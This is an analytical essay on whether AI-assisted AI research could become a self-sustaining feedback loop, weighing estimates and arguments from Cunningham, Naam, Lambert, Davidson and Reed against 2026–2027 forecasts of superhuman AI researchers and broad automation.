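Suppose, as an invented example, that the effect of past progress is 0.4 and that 1% more efficiency makes a model 0.8% more capable. If 1% more capability speeds up improvements by 0.5%, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and progress slows down. If it speeds them up by 0.9%, the total is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.12, and progress accelerates. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take if the first one took a year.

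| Total | 1st doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 21 months | 42 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.12 | 12 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |

Even if progress "fizzles out", efficiency still improves a thousandfold after ten doublings, but this takes over 20 years. At 1.12, doubling times shrink so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after about 12.5 years. That can't happen, so the elasticities would have to fall at some point.

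### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling every year, which implies that research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to maintain the pace. They also estimated from Epoch AI's data that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's index score. So the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by about 15%, because 4.5 such increases roughly double productivity.

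One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by only about half, so the loop would be too weak. (The staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, so the two figures don't match exactly.)

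Even 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains. Thomas Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times would give about 6%. Research also depends on experiments, so making researchers more productive doesn't raise total research effort by the same proportion.

But 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest points may have been worth more than the early ones. Anthropic's informal staff polls offer weak evidence on this. The Indian Express reports that the 12-fold productivity gain in those polls was double what employees had reported a few months earlier. If models gained four index points in that time, each point was worth 19%, which is above the threshold, but if they gained eight, each was worth only 9%.

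The 15% threshold is uncertain too. By some estimates, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. With research inputs still tripling, the threshold falls to about 7%, and even the 9% estimate is above it. But research inputs may also have grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total inputs grew much faster than threefold, the threshold goes back up.

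In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose", describe it as a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. I think their caution is right, because the central estimate is that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet, but plausible changes to the inputs reverse that conclusion.

### What could run short

The elasticities can also change as AI improves, because research needs several inputs and the scarcest one may set the pace.

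Human judgement is one possible bottleneck. Naam describes data from Anthropic in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none of them autonomously. If people still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results, making AI labour cheaper will speed up research less and less.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the technology. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves. Other improvements have a fixed limit. Code that already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve slows it down.

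Computing power for experiments may be the most important bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. A company with enough chips for 100 experiments a month can't run 1,000 just because AI has designed them. But it might learn more from the same chips if AI is good at picking the best 100, or at designing smaller ones that answer the same questions.

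AI researchers also need inference compute. OpenAI's 100-fold increase can't be repeated for long because it is an increase in a share, which must have started at 1% or less and can't exceed 100%. Spending more on agents may also achieve little. In the model-training contest that METR uses as a test case, agents' progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. More efficient inference would create another feedback loop by letting the same chips run more agents, but the levelling-off suggests this loop is currently weak.

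The supply of training compute matters because some algorithms only work well in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model at a time. The design might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, but make a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. If much past progress came from algorithms like this, a company that couldn't keep increasing the size of its training runs would progress more slowly. But researchers with a fixed amount of compute would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at that scale, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

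Finally, models may run short of good data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, including better filtering of web pages and better practice tasks. Filtering looks like a one-time gain, but AI could help build new practice tasks. Other researchers have found that most algorithmic progress comes from getting more out of existing data. If they are right, data is less likely to be a bottleneck.

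METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. This is useful evidence about the near future, but a limit that doesn't matter at twice the old pace could still slow research at ten times the old pace.

### Can AI labour replace experiments?

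Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if each is much less useful without the other. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out whether research labour and computing power are substitutes or complements in AI companies. The two were substitutes in the basic version of their model, but complements in a version that accounted for the growing size of experiments on the best AI models. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive.

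The difference greatly affects forecasts. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, points out that some well-known models assume large gains from extra researchers. An illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. The formula that Kwa cites, which holds computing power fixed, implies that doubling researchers' productivity makes research only about 1.5 times as fast.

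| Assumption | Effect of twice the research labour | Effect of ten times the research labour |
|---|---|---|
| Formula cited by Kwa | 1.5 times | 3.5 times |
| Eth and Davidson | 2 times | 10 times |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.6 times | 24 times |

The last column extends each assumption from a doubling to a tenfold increase, which may not be realistic. But it shows why people can agree that AI will do a lot of research and still disagree about how fast progress will be.

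### Naam's estimate

Naam thinks the software feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he calls this estimate tentative. Cunningham and colleagues' figures are more favourable, since their 9% is more than half of the 15% needed. On their assumptions, a loop as weak as Naam's would mean that AI had multiplied research effort by only about 1.3 to 1.6 since early 2025, instead of by four.

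One of Naam's main pieces of evidence comes from OpenAI, where Naam reports that token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. If the relationship was steady, each doubling of tokens came with roughly 7% more experiments.

This comparison may understate what the AI contributed. OpenAI's agents may have designed better experiments or done work that didn't lead to an experiment. If chips were the bottleneck, even excellent AI researchers couldn't have run many more experiments. But a chip shortage would still weaken the feedback loop, so that explanation only partly answers Naam.

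In his second essay, Naam asks whether companies could get around diminishing returns by running millions of AI researchers at once. Extra agents clearly help with separate jobs, because twice as many agents can do twice as many jobs. On a single hard problem, they may repeat each other's ideas. If output is proportional to the number of agents raised to the power of 0.5, doubling output takes 4 times as many agents. At a power of 0.2, it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1, 1,024 times as many.

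Naam finds that the clearest evidence on larger teams is worse than any of these. Each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds about as much as the previous one, or less. If every doubling of software efficiency requires a fixed percentage more research, such returns are too weak to keep AI research speeding itself up. But Naam wishes there were more experiments, and the existing ones use today's models. Future agents may be better at dividing up problems and building on each other's results.

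Naam expects AI systems to improve themselves autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He doesn't expect AI progress to be slow, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

### Lambert's argument from friction

In March 2026, Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects that self-improvement would be "lossy" because companies waste more of their effort as they add computing power and agents. He expects progress over the next few years to be closer to linear than exponential.

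Lambert argues that agents are good at improving one number, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. A change that lowers a model's prediction error doesn't necessarily make the model more useful. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. During his doctorate, people were very excited about software that would automatically find better model designs, but the software never changed his job.

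Lambert also doubts that companies can put thousands of agents to good use on one problem. A researcher might benefit a lot from three or four agents and somewhat from 30, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks every day. He illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If 90% of a project can be divided among agents and the other 10% can't, 10 agents make it 5.3 times as fast, 100 make it 9.2 times as fast, and no number of agents can make it more than 10 times as fast.

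Later events count against the strongest version of this claim. Lambert wrote that it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 AI workers at a single problem, but Naam reports that OpenAI had about that many agents working at once during the 88-hour run that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. As Naam points out, we can't tell from the number of agents how much the extra ones contributed. Mathematics also suits large teams of agents unusually well, because they don't have to compete for chips to run big experiments.

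The remaining friction Lambert describes is organisational. Research leaders have to decide who gets the chips, and he doubts they would give AI systems working alone billions of dollars' worth of computing. Local opposition can also get in the way. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

These frictions would slow research, but not all of them would stop it from accelerating. If waiting for approval always wastes half of a company's research time, progress is half as fast, but the feedback loop is just as strong. Friction weakens the loop only if it gets worse as AI improves. Under Amdahl's law, for example, the 10% of the work that agents can't share takes up more and more of the remaining time. Lambert gives good reasons to expect this kind of friction, but he doesn't estimate whether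 it is large enough to bring the total below 1.

### The case for a software-driven acceleration

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, and his colleagues focus more on what happens after AI takes over all of the research. Their *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback loops could then overcome diminishing returns, even without more hardware.

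Full automation changes the calculation because the 9% estimate comes from AI that assists people, and the number of people is limited. Once AI researchers do all the work, software that halves the computing power each one needs lets the same chips run twice as many. Research effort can therefore double without any hiring, even if the AI researchers are no smarter.

Whether this leads to an acceleration depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Davidson measures this with a quantity called r, which researchers commonly estimate as

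r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In Davidson's simple version, progress accelerates if r is above 1, in which case his illustrative curves rise steeply within 5 to 8 months of full automation. If r is below 1, the AI researchers run out of good ideas faster than their numbers grow, and progress slows.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and inputs both triple every year. This makes r exactly 1, so we can't use their assumption to determine whether r is above or below the threshold. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Much of the probability was above 1, but the ranges also extended below 1.

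Estimates of r may be too high because some algorithms work best in large training runs, and companies kept making their training runs larger. Davidson accepts this but thinks the effect is probably small. In his invented example, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times as much compute as it used in 2025. With its 2025 algorithms, it would have needed about 3.3 times as much compute as it used in 2026 to get the same result. At the 2025 scale, however, the 2026 algorithms are only 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones. Davidson thinks companies compare their algorithms every few months, so training runs don't have time to grow enough to inflate the gains very much.

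A small correction can still matter when r is close to 1. Going from 3.3 to 2.5 reduces the growth rate by about a quarter. That would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.91, so progress would slow down over time instead of speeding up. These numbers are illustrative, and Davidson wants AI companies to publish the real ones.

Naam's evidence on large teams is a more serious challenge. Doubling the number of AI researchers helps much less if the new ones mostly have the same ideas. Estimates of r come from a period when companies were adding people and chips, so they may not apply to a million copies of one model. Davidson's side can reply that Naam measured how well current agents cooperate, and they aren't yet good enough to automate AI research.

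Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports Davidson's optimistic view that perhaps only dozens of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today, while a company could run thousands or millions of AI researchers. He thought this might increase capabilities a thousandfold in a year, which would be about ten doublings, or one every five weeks.

AI research could still accelerate if the software loop is weak, because AI could also design better chips and help build more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes acceleration as more likely than not from software alone or from software and chip technology together, and very likely eventually if AI also improves chip production. These extra loops take longer because somebody has to build factories. In another loop, a better model can earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data.

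Even if AI research keeps speeding itself up, progress need not become infinite. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord stresses how long each generation of AI takes to produce the next. If the first new generation takes six months, the next three months, the next six weeks, and so on, an unlimited number of generations fit into one year. But if training and testing always take at least a month, at most about a dozen fit. Progress could still be faster than exponential if each generation brings a larger improvement than the last. Ord concludes that infinite growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

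### Why today's acceleration doesn't settle it

METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is good evidence that AI helps with AI research. But it doesn't show whether AI research would keep speeding itself up if staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing, because Anthropic was increasing those inputs.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but even steady growth contributes to the overall pace, and we can't tell how much of that pace would remain without it. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some sceptics think Anthropic's progress depends on compute spending that is growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

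According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started Anthropic's acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. That makes AI a more likely cause, but not necessarily one that keeps getting stronger. A feedback loop that will eventually fade can still keep progress faster than before for a long time. In the invented example with a total of 0.8, suppose algorithmic efficiency is tripling every year when a new AI model suddenly doubles research effort. Efficiency now grows ninefold a year. If no other input increases, the pace gradually falls, but it takes about 2.3 years to return to tripling. Anthropic's acceleration had lasted only about a year when METR measured it.

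The confidential data don't clearly resolve this either. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the public report had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Outsiders also disagree about what the growing use of AI in research means. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some observers who see it as a sign that full automation is coming, and others who see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Both groups would expect researchers to become more productive for a while, but they would expect different things once the easy gains are gone.

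Naam reports that Anthropic considers more powerful AI key to maintaining its current pace. If so, some of AI's help goes toward offsetting the growing difficulty of research. For the loop to sustain itself, AI would have to offset all of that difficulty without the extra chips and staff that Anthropic now adds every year.

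## Would self-improving AI become able to do most jobs?

If AI research keeps speeding itself up without extra staff or chips, AI systems would get much better at the tasks that research requires, such as writing training code, running experiments and finding more efficient algorithms. But AI research doesn't involve calming an angry customer, negotiating with a supplier or deciding which of a company's web pages matter most this year. People who agree that AI is speeding up AI research still disagree about whether AI would also learn to do work like this.

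### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities, which makes this disagreement more precise. Better algorithms can improve both kinds, but only narrow capabilities help produce better algorithms, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration doesn't include broad ones. A company could therefore meet that condition with models that would be very bad at managing a shop.

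Broad capabilities accelerate too only if better algorithms keep helping them enough. Cunningham and colleagues add a term for this:

(total strength of the loops) + (change in the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities) > 1

The added term is the percentage change in that effect when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. It is zero if efficiency gains keep improving broad capabilities by as much as before, and negative if they start improving them by less.

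In the invented example where the loops add up to 1.12, efficiency grows about 9% faster after each doubling. If each doubling also makes further gains 20% less useful for broad capabilities, the added term is about −0.32 and the sum is 0.80. After ten doublings, efficiency is growing 2.3 times as fast as it was at the start, but broad capabilities are growing only a quarter as fast as they were. If the loss of usefulness per doubling were less than about 8%, both would accelerate.

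Efficiency gains could become less helpful if existing methods are enough to make AI better than people at optimising algorithms, but a shortage of data limits it at other work. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. They think the effect of efficiency on AI capabilities in general has stayed roughly constant, but they measure those capabilities with an index of benchmark results, which may miss the work in question.

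### Reed's argument

In May 2026, Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argued that automating AI research won't quickly produce AI that is better than people at everything. His argument has five steps:

1. AI systems get good at most things only by practising them.
2. AI companies don't have the data their models would need to practise most kinds of work.
3. Learning from fewer examples doesn't help when there are no examples.
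4. Simulations can't create the missing data.
5. So broad ability has to wait until people use AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an isolated data centre full of AI researchers to produce models that score ever higher on tests but don't work nearly as well outside. He accepts that companies may automate AI research soon, so his objection applies even if the feedback loop is strong.

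### Does every skill need its own practice?

Reed's main evidence is that AI abilities are uneven. For example, he says a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be nowhere near able to practise law. He also thinks AI companies behave as if they have to teach skills one at a time. Mechanize, which builds practice environments for these companies, says each one takes a week's work by an engineer who has found a particular failure in a leading model. Reed argues that if training on a few subjects taught models everything else, the companies would have shown this by now.

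Companies' behaviour is weak evidence, though, because a company that wanted to sell legal software would still pay for legal training even if practising mathematics gave a model most of the same benefit. The transfer experiments also count against a strict version of Reed's first step, since mathematics training improved small models' conversation about 40% to 70% as much as direct training did.

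Partial transfer can be enough for a search tool but not for an employee. Suppose direct practice at a job would raise the share of a model's work that experts accept from 10% to 90%, and practice at mathematics and coding produces half of that gain. Experts would then accept 50% of the model's work, even though it had never practised the job. That would be good enough for a customer who can easily check results, because they would get a good one in two attempts on average, but not for a company that wanted to leave the model unsupervised for a year.

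### Is the data really missing?

Reed distinguishes writing about a task from a record of someone doing it. A public code repository is a record of the work, and he thinks this is one reason AI has got good at coding so quickly. For most other work, the internet has mainly descriptions and advice. He compares training on this material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. In his experience, Claude could write persuasive strategy advice for the card game Dominion but wasn't great at playing it.

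To show how much this matters, Reed asks how good AI would be at coding if the internet had never existed. He guesses that companies would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for its absence, and he thinks most occupations are in that position today.

AI companies could pay people to create the missing records. In a footnote, Reed imagines Anthropic building factories and having the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. Suppose a company recorded 100 people in each of 1,000 occupations for a year. At $100,000 per person, this would cost $10 billion and produce about 200,000 hours of recordings per occupation. If coding would have needed 20 billion hours, the recordings for each occupation would be only one hundred-thousandth of that amount.

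But this comparison is too pessimistic, because the model can already read, write and use software. The office-trained model described earlier nearly tripled its success rate on new office tasks after imitating 3,000 successful attempts and practising on 363 tasks. Those tasks were easier to learn from than most real work because programs graded them. Still, the result shows that a capable model can learn something useful from thousands of examples instead of billions.

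AI companies can also learn from their own operations. Reed counts coding as a clear exception to his argument because Anthropic is its own customer, and he adds some marketing, communications and legal work. The list could be longer, since a large AI company also employs accountants, recruiters and managers, so his second step is more convincing for farming or diplomacy than for ordinary office work.

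Reed can fairly reply that recording workers and running factories are themselves slow and expensive contact with the real economy. Buying experience therefore doesn't refute his conclusion, but it does weaken the claim that AI companies must wait for millions of customers.

### Learning after arrival

A new employee starts with no data about the company and usually becomes useful within months. An AI system that learned as quickly as a person could do the same, although higher sample efficiency wouldn't help it learn a job from data that doesn't exist.

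Suppose a job takes 1,000 pieces of feedback to learn, 700 about the occupation in general and 300 about the particular company. If the company provides five a day, a single AI worker needs 200 working days to learn the job. If the developer has AI workers at 1,000 such companies and combines what they learn, collecting the general feedback takes less than a day. The company-specific feedback still takes 60 working days, or about three months. If the system needs only a tenth as much feedback, that falls to six working days.

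So even if Reed is right that the experience has to come from the workplace, the wait could be short. It would be long only for lessons that depend on rare events. The software company has one December traffic peak a year, so a system that needs to see two of them will take at least a year, no matter how clever it is.

Reed answers that AI researchers in a data centre couldn't develop such a fast learner. To compare two learning methods, they would need a varied set of real problems, as evolution had, and he doubts they would have one. Without this objection, his third step would mostly concern where an AI system learns a job, rather than whether it can learn it.

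### Can simulated customers replace real ones?

Reed gives two reasons why simulation won't work. The first is that automated researchers can't tell whether a model is improving at a skill without access to the real task. He estimates that project maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that pass a benchmark's automatic checks. He also thinks the only meaningful test of running a restaurant is to open one, a point he takes from the blogger Scott Alexander.

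Reed's more basic reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. People's market choices partly create the information about what they want, so nobody can collect it beforehand. Reed compares this to preparing for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the plan becomes useless almost as soon as the other players start making moves.

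More computing doesn't correct a simulation's wrong assumptions. Suppose a simulated restaurant correctly identifies the better menu in 70% of pairs, and its mistakes come from wrong assumptions about customers. Running the simulation a million times for each pair removes the effect of luck within it, but the worse menu will still come out ahead in 30% of pairs. AlphaGo could learn by playing against itself because the rules of Go contain everything that determines who wins, but no such rules exist for a restaurant.

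However, people who open restaurants can't simulate their customers perfectly either. They prepare as well as they can, see what sells and change the menu. An AI system could also prepare in simulation and learn the rest after opening, so even a poor simulation might reduce the real experience it needs. Many jobs also depend very little on unknown preferences. A bookkeeper's work changes when tax law does, but the correct entries don't depend on customers' tastes.

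The fourth step therefore works best for entrepreneurs, politicians and product designers. It could also extend to other jobs because of a complication that Reed credits to Herbie Bradley. As AI takes over some tasks, the remaining work changes, so data that a company collected beforehand may describe jobs that no longer exist.

### How slow is deployment?

If broad ability depends on people using AI throughout the economy, the timing depends on how quickly they adopt it. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay that favours this view, says court cases, regulation, old computer systems and politics are among the things that can delay adoption. It also argues that AI companies can't avoid deployment by doing everything internally, because customers eventually have to pay for training. The essay quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that his company could go bankrupt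 if it bought $1 trillion of computing a year and revenue then grew fivefold instead of tenfold.

But adoption can also speed itself up, because better models bring in money for the chips and data needed to build still better ones. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this can happen within a single company as well as across an economy. Reed's view therefore doesn't rule out an acceleration, but it would have to depend on customers paying for the models.

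Paid use of AI is growing very quickly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and had been growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 when he wrote. These figures don't show how many occupations the customers work in or whether they share useful data, but they make it harder to assume that a process driven by deployment must take decades.

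### Routes from search to general ability

A search tool without good judgement could still help create a system that has it, because automated research might find a better way for machines to learn. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* expresses scepticism about a sudden takeoff and suggests that current systems may be better at exploiting existing ideas than at creating new ones. It still predicts that AI will help find new approaches within the coming decade, at first by assisting human researchers. Dwarkesh Patel used to find this route implausible but now expects it to work.

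Researchers can measure learning speed without any customers, contrary to Reed's objection that they would have no suitable problems for comparing learning methods. They could invent 1,000 unfamiliar tasks, including new programming languages, board games and simulated companies with strange rules, and count how many examples each method needs to reach 90% accuracy. If the current method needs 1,000 examples and a new one needs 50, the new one learns faster. A search tool could work on this problem because "find a method that needs fewer examples on these tasks" is a well-specified task.

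The search might be expensive, since testing 10,000 methods at $100,000 each would cost $1 billion. The winning method might also be good only at learning invented games. But this route would matter most if it worked, because a system that learned well on the job could do work that nobody had prepared it for.

AI companies might also use cheap search to build practice environments for every occupation. If 1,000 occupations each needed 500 environments, and each environment took one engineer-week to build, the work would take 10,000 engineer-years, or about $3 billion at $300,000 a year. If AI reduced the cost a hundredfold, the total would be $30 million.

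On these invented numbers, companies could afford to teach skills one at a time even without AI, so Reed's description of this approach as a war of attrition doesn't show that it will fail. Making the environments resemble real jobs is harder. Each of Mechanize's environments starts with a failure that an engineer has noticed, and an AI system that doesn't understand a job may not notice what it is getting wrong. Someone who does the work would probably have to help.

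Companies may also not need AI with general ability if enough bounded services cover most of the work, as Eric Drexler proposed. Suppose ten employees have similar jobs and AI services can do 90% of each one. If the company can combine the remaining work, one person can do it all, and the other nine might lose their jobs even though the AI services couldn't do any of the ten jobs alone.

This depends on separating out the remaining work, which often involves deciding what the services should do. If the ten employees each spend 10% of their time talking to their own long-standing clients, one person may not be able to replace them. Existing companies may also be slow to reorganise. Reed thinks an AI company's best strategy could be to enter industries one by one and run the whole business itself, which would give it the revenue and the data.

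### What each improvement would change

The various gains that people call AI progress would affect the two kinds of work differently. The entries in this table are judgements based on the evidence so far, not measurements.

| Gain | Well-specified tasks | Open-ended work | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper inference | Large gain, from more attempts per dollar | Small gain, mostly cheaper drafts and monitoring | Good checkers exist for the first kind of work but not the second |
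| More training compute | Large gain, because each attempt is better | Moderate gain | Larger models keep improving where data is plentiful, and some of this carries over |
| Higher algorithmic efficiency | Large gain, similar to having more training compute | Moderate gain that may fade | The new algorithms work at full scale, not just on small tests |
| Higher sample efficiency | Small gain where practice is cheap, larger where each trial is expensive | Large gain once the system starts the job | The workplace gives frequent and honest feedback |
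| A new method for learning on the job | Moderate gain, mainly on unfamiliar tasks | Very large gain | Someone finds such a method, and it works outside the tests used to find it |

With cheaper inference, the software company could pay less to have the routine sped up, or have the AI try more versions of it. Cheaper inference would help little with looking after performance all year, because the company would still have to decide which routines matter. A system that learned on the job might take over that decision after a few months of seeing which slowdowns led to complaints.

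The evidence is much better for the first three rows than for the last two. The fall in the computing needed to match GPT-2, for example, doesn't measure how much less data a model needs to learn a new job. If much of the progress in algorithms came from better data, as Reed believes, algorithmic efficiency could keep rising quickly for years without making models much better at learning from a few examples.

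The last two rows would also make deployment more valuable. A system that learns slowly gains little from a month at a company, so its owner may prefer to keep it on tasks with automatic checkers. When a month of experience makes it noticeably better, the owner has a reason to put it in as many workplaces as possible.

### The forecasts

The fastest forecasts come from the *AI 2027* team, named after a 2025 scenario of how AI might develop through the end of 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human team with no AI. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive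 before 2028.

These forecasts have changed quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines than before. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, then gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change since then was METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

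Their track record suggests that they usually predict progress too early, but not by a huge margin. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. In July they raised this estimate to about 75%.

Most of the methods behind the November forecast predict when the AI researcher will arrive. They extend trends in the quality of AI's research decisions, in productivity and in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles. Predicting when AI will be able to do all white-collar work takes another assumption. Suppose a forecaster gives the superhuman researcher a 70% chance of arriving before 2028 and AI that can do all white-collar work a 50% chance. Since AI that can do all white-collar work can also do AI research, the forecaster must give it a 71% chance (50/70) of arriving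 before 2028 if the researcher does. Reed would put this chance far lower.

Naam would object to an earlier step in the argument. He notes that in influential forecasts, AI completes tasks in 2027 that would take people years, while he estimates OpenAI's 80% time horizon on everyday work at 16 minutes. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

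Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. They also think the pace of human and organisational change, more than AI capability, will limit how fast society changes. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want to find out which of these delays people can safely shorten.

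*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Rapid progress in AI models doesn't by itself refute the paper's view, because a capable AI system could arrive much earlier than expected and hospitals, courts and factories could still change slowly.

| View | AI research | Most other work | What sets the pace |
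|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI that can automate all white-collar work | Progress in AI research |
| Reed | May become automated soon | Broad ability comes later, through use in the real economy | Access to real problems and feedback |
| *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* | Faster, with people and AI working together at first | Uneven progress, probably without runaway growth in the wider economy this decade | Cost, adoption and physical limits |
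| Kapoor and colleagues | Rapid progress on checkable tasks, but agents can't yet do open-ended research | Large changes, but slower than progress in capabilities | Human and organisational change |

The main disagreement is about whether AI can develop broad ability before people use it widely. Lifland and colleagues think that a company with superhuman AI researchers could probably develop this ability within months. Reed thinks the company would lack the experience its models need. Kapoor and colleagues add a second disagreement, because they expect organisations to take a long time to make full use of an ability once it exists. Even if Lifland and colleagues are right about ability, this delay could leave most people in their jobs at the end of 2027.

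The two disagreements are easy to confuse because both involve adoption. On either view, a hospital that takes three years to approve an AI system delays the system's benefits. On Reed's view, it also delays the system's improvement, because the model learns nothing about that hospital's work in the meantime.

### Large effects without an autonomous employee

A search tool could change the economy a great deal without being able to do a whole job. Suppose well-specified tasks take up 30% of workers' time. If AI does those tasks at almost no cost and workers spend the freed time on the rest of their work, output rises by up to 43%, because each unit of output now takes only 70% as much of their time. If customers didn't want 43% more of what they produce, some workers would lose their jobs instead.

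Cunningham and colleagues also expect a narrow acceleration to reach beyond AI research, plausibly to much of mathematics and most kinds of coding, where results are easier to check. Progress would be extremely uneven, so a company's software might improve every week while its sales meetings stayed much the same.

Some of the dangers don't depend on general ability. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who expects the AI systems that emerge from the feedback loop to be able to "very quickly develop novel weapons". It also quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. Mother Jones describes that timescale as an outlier even among people who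 worry about such risks.

Reed's argument gives some reason to doubt the part about weapons. He doesn't think an isolated data centre could design mosquito-sized killer drones, because a good design would need feedback from prototypes that crash and from people at the front. The same would apply to other physical weapons, except where simulations are already accurate enough to replace most tests.

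This argument is much less reassuring about hacking. An attacker can have a search tool practise on a copy of a program in a data centre. The tool can tell whether a break-in worked without help from customers or experts, and failed attempts do the attacker very little harm. The Indian Express reports that several high-profile hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026 had already raised security fears when METR published its report.

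Reed suggests that AI policy may be paying too much attention to what companies do with AI internally, since he expects superintelligence to come from deployment. That conclusion doesn't follow for skills that a model can practise and check inside a data centre. A company could develop a very dangerous hacking system before any customer had used it, even if it couldn't manage a small shop.

Defenders can use the same tools, but their work depends more on organisations. Suppose attackers and defenders each take an hour to find a flaw in a hospital's software. The attackers can use it immediately, but the defenders have to write a fix, test it and persuade the hospital to install it, which might take a month. Making the search ten times faster saves each side 54 minutes and leaves the hospital exposed for almost as long as before.
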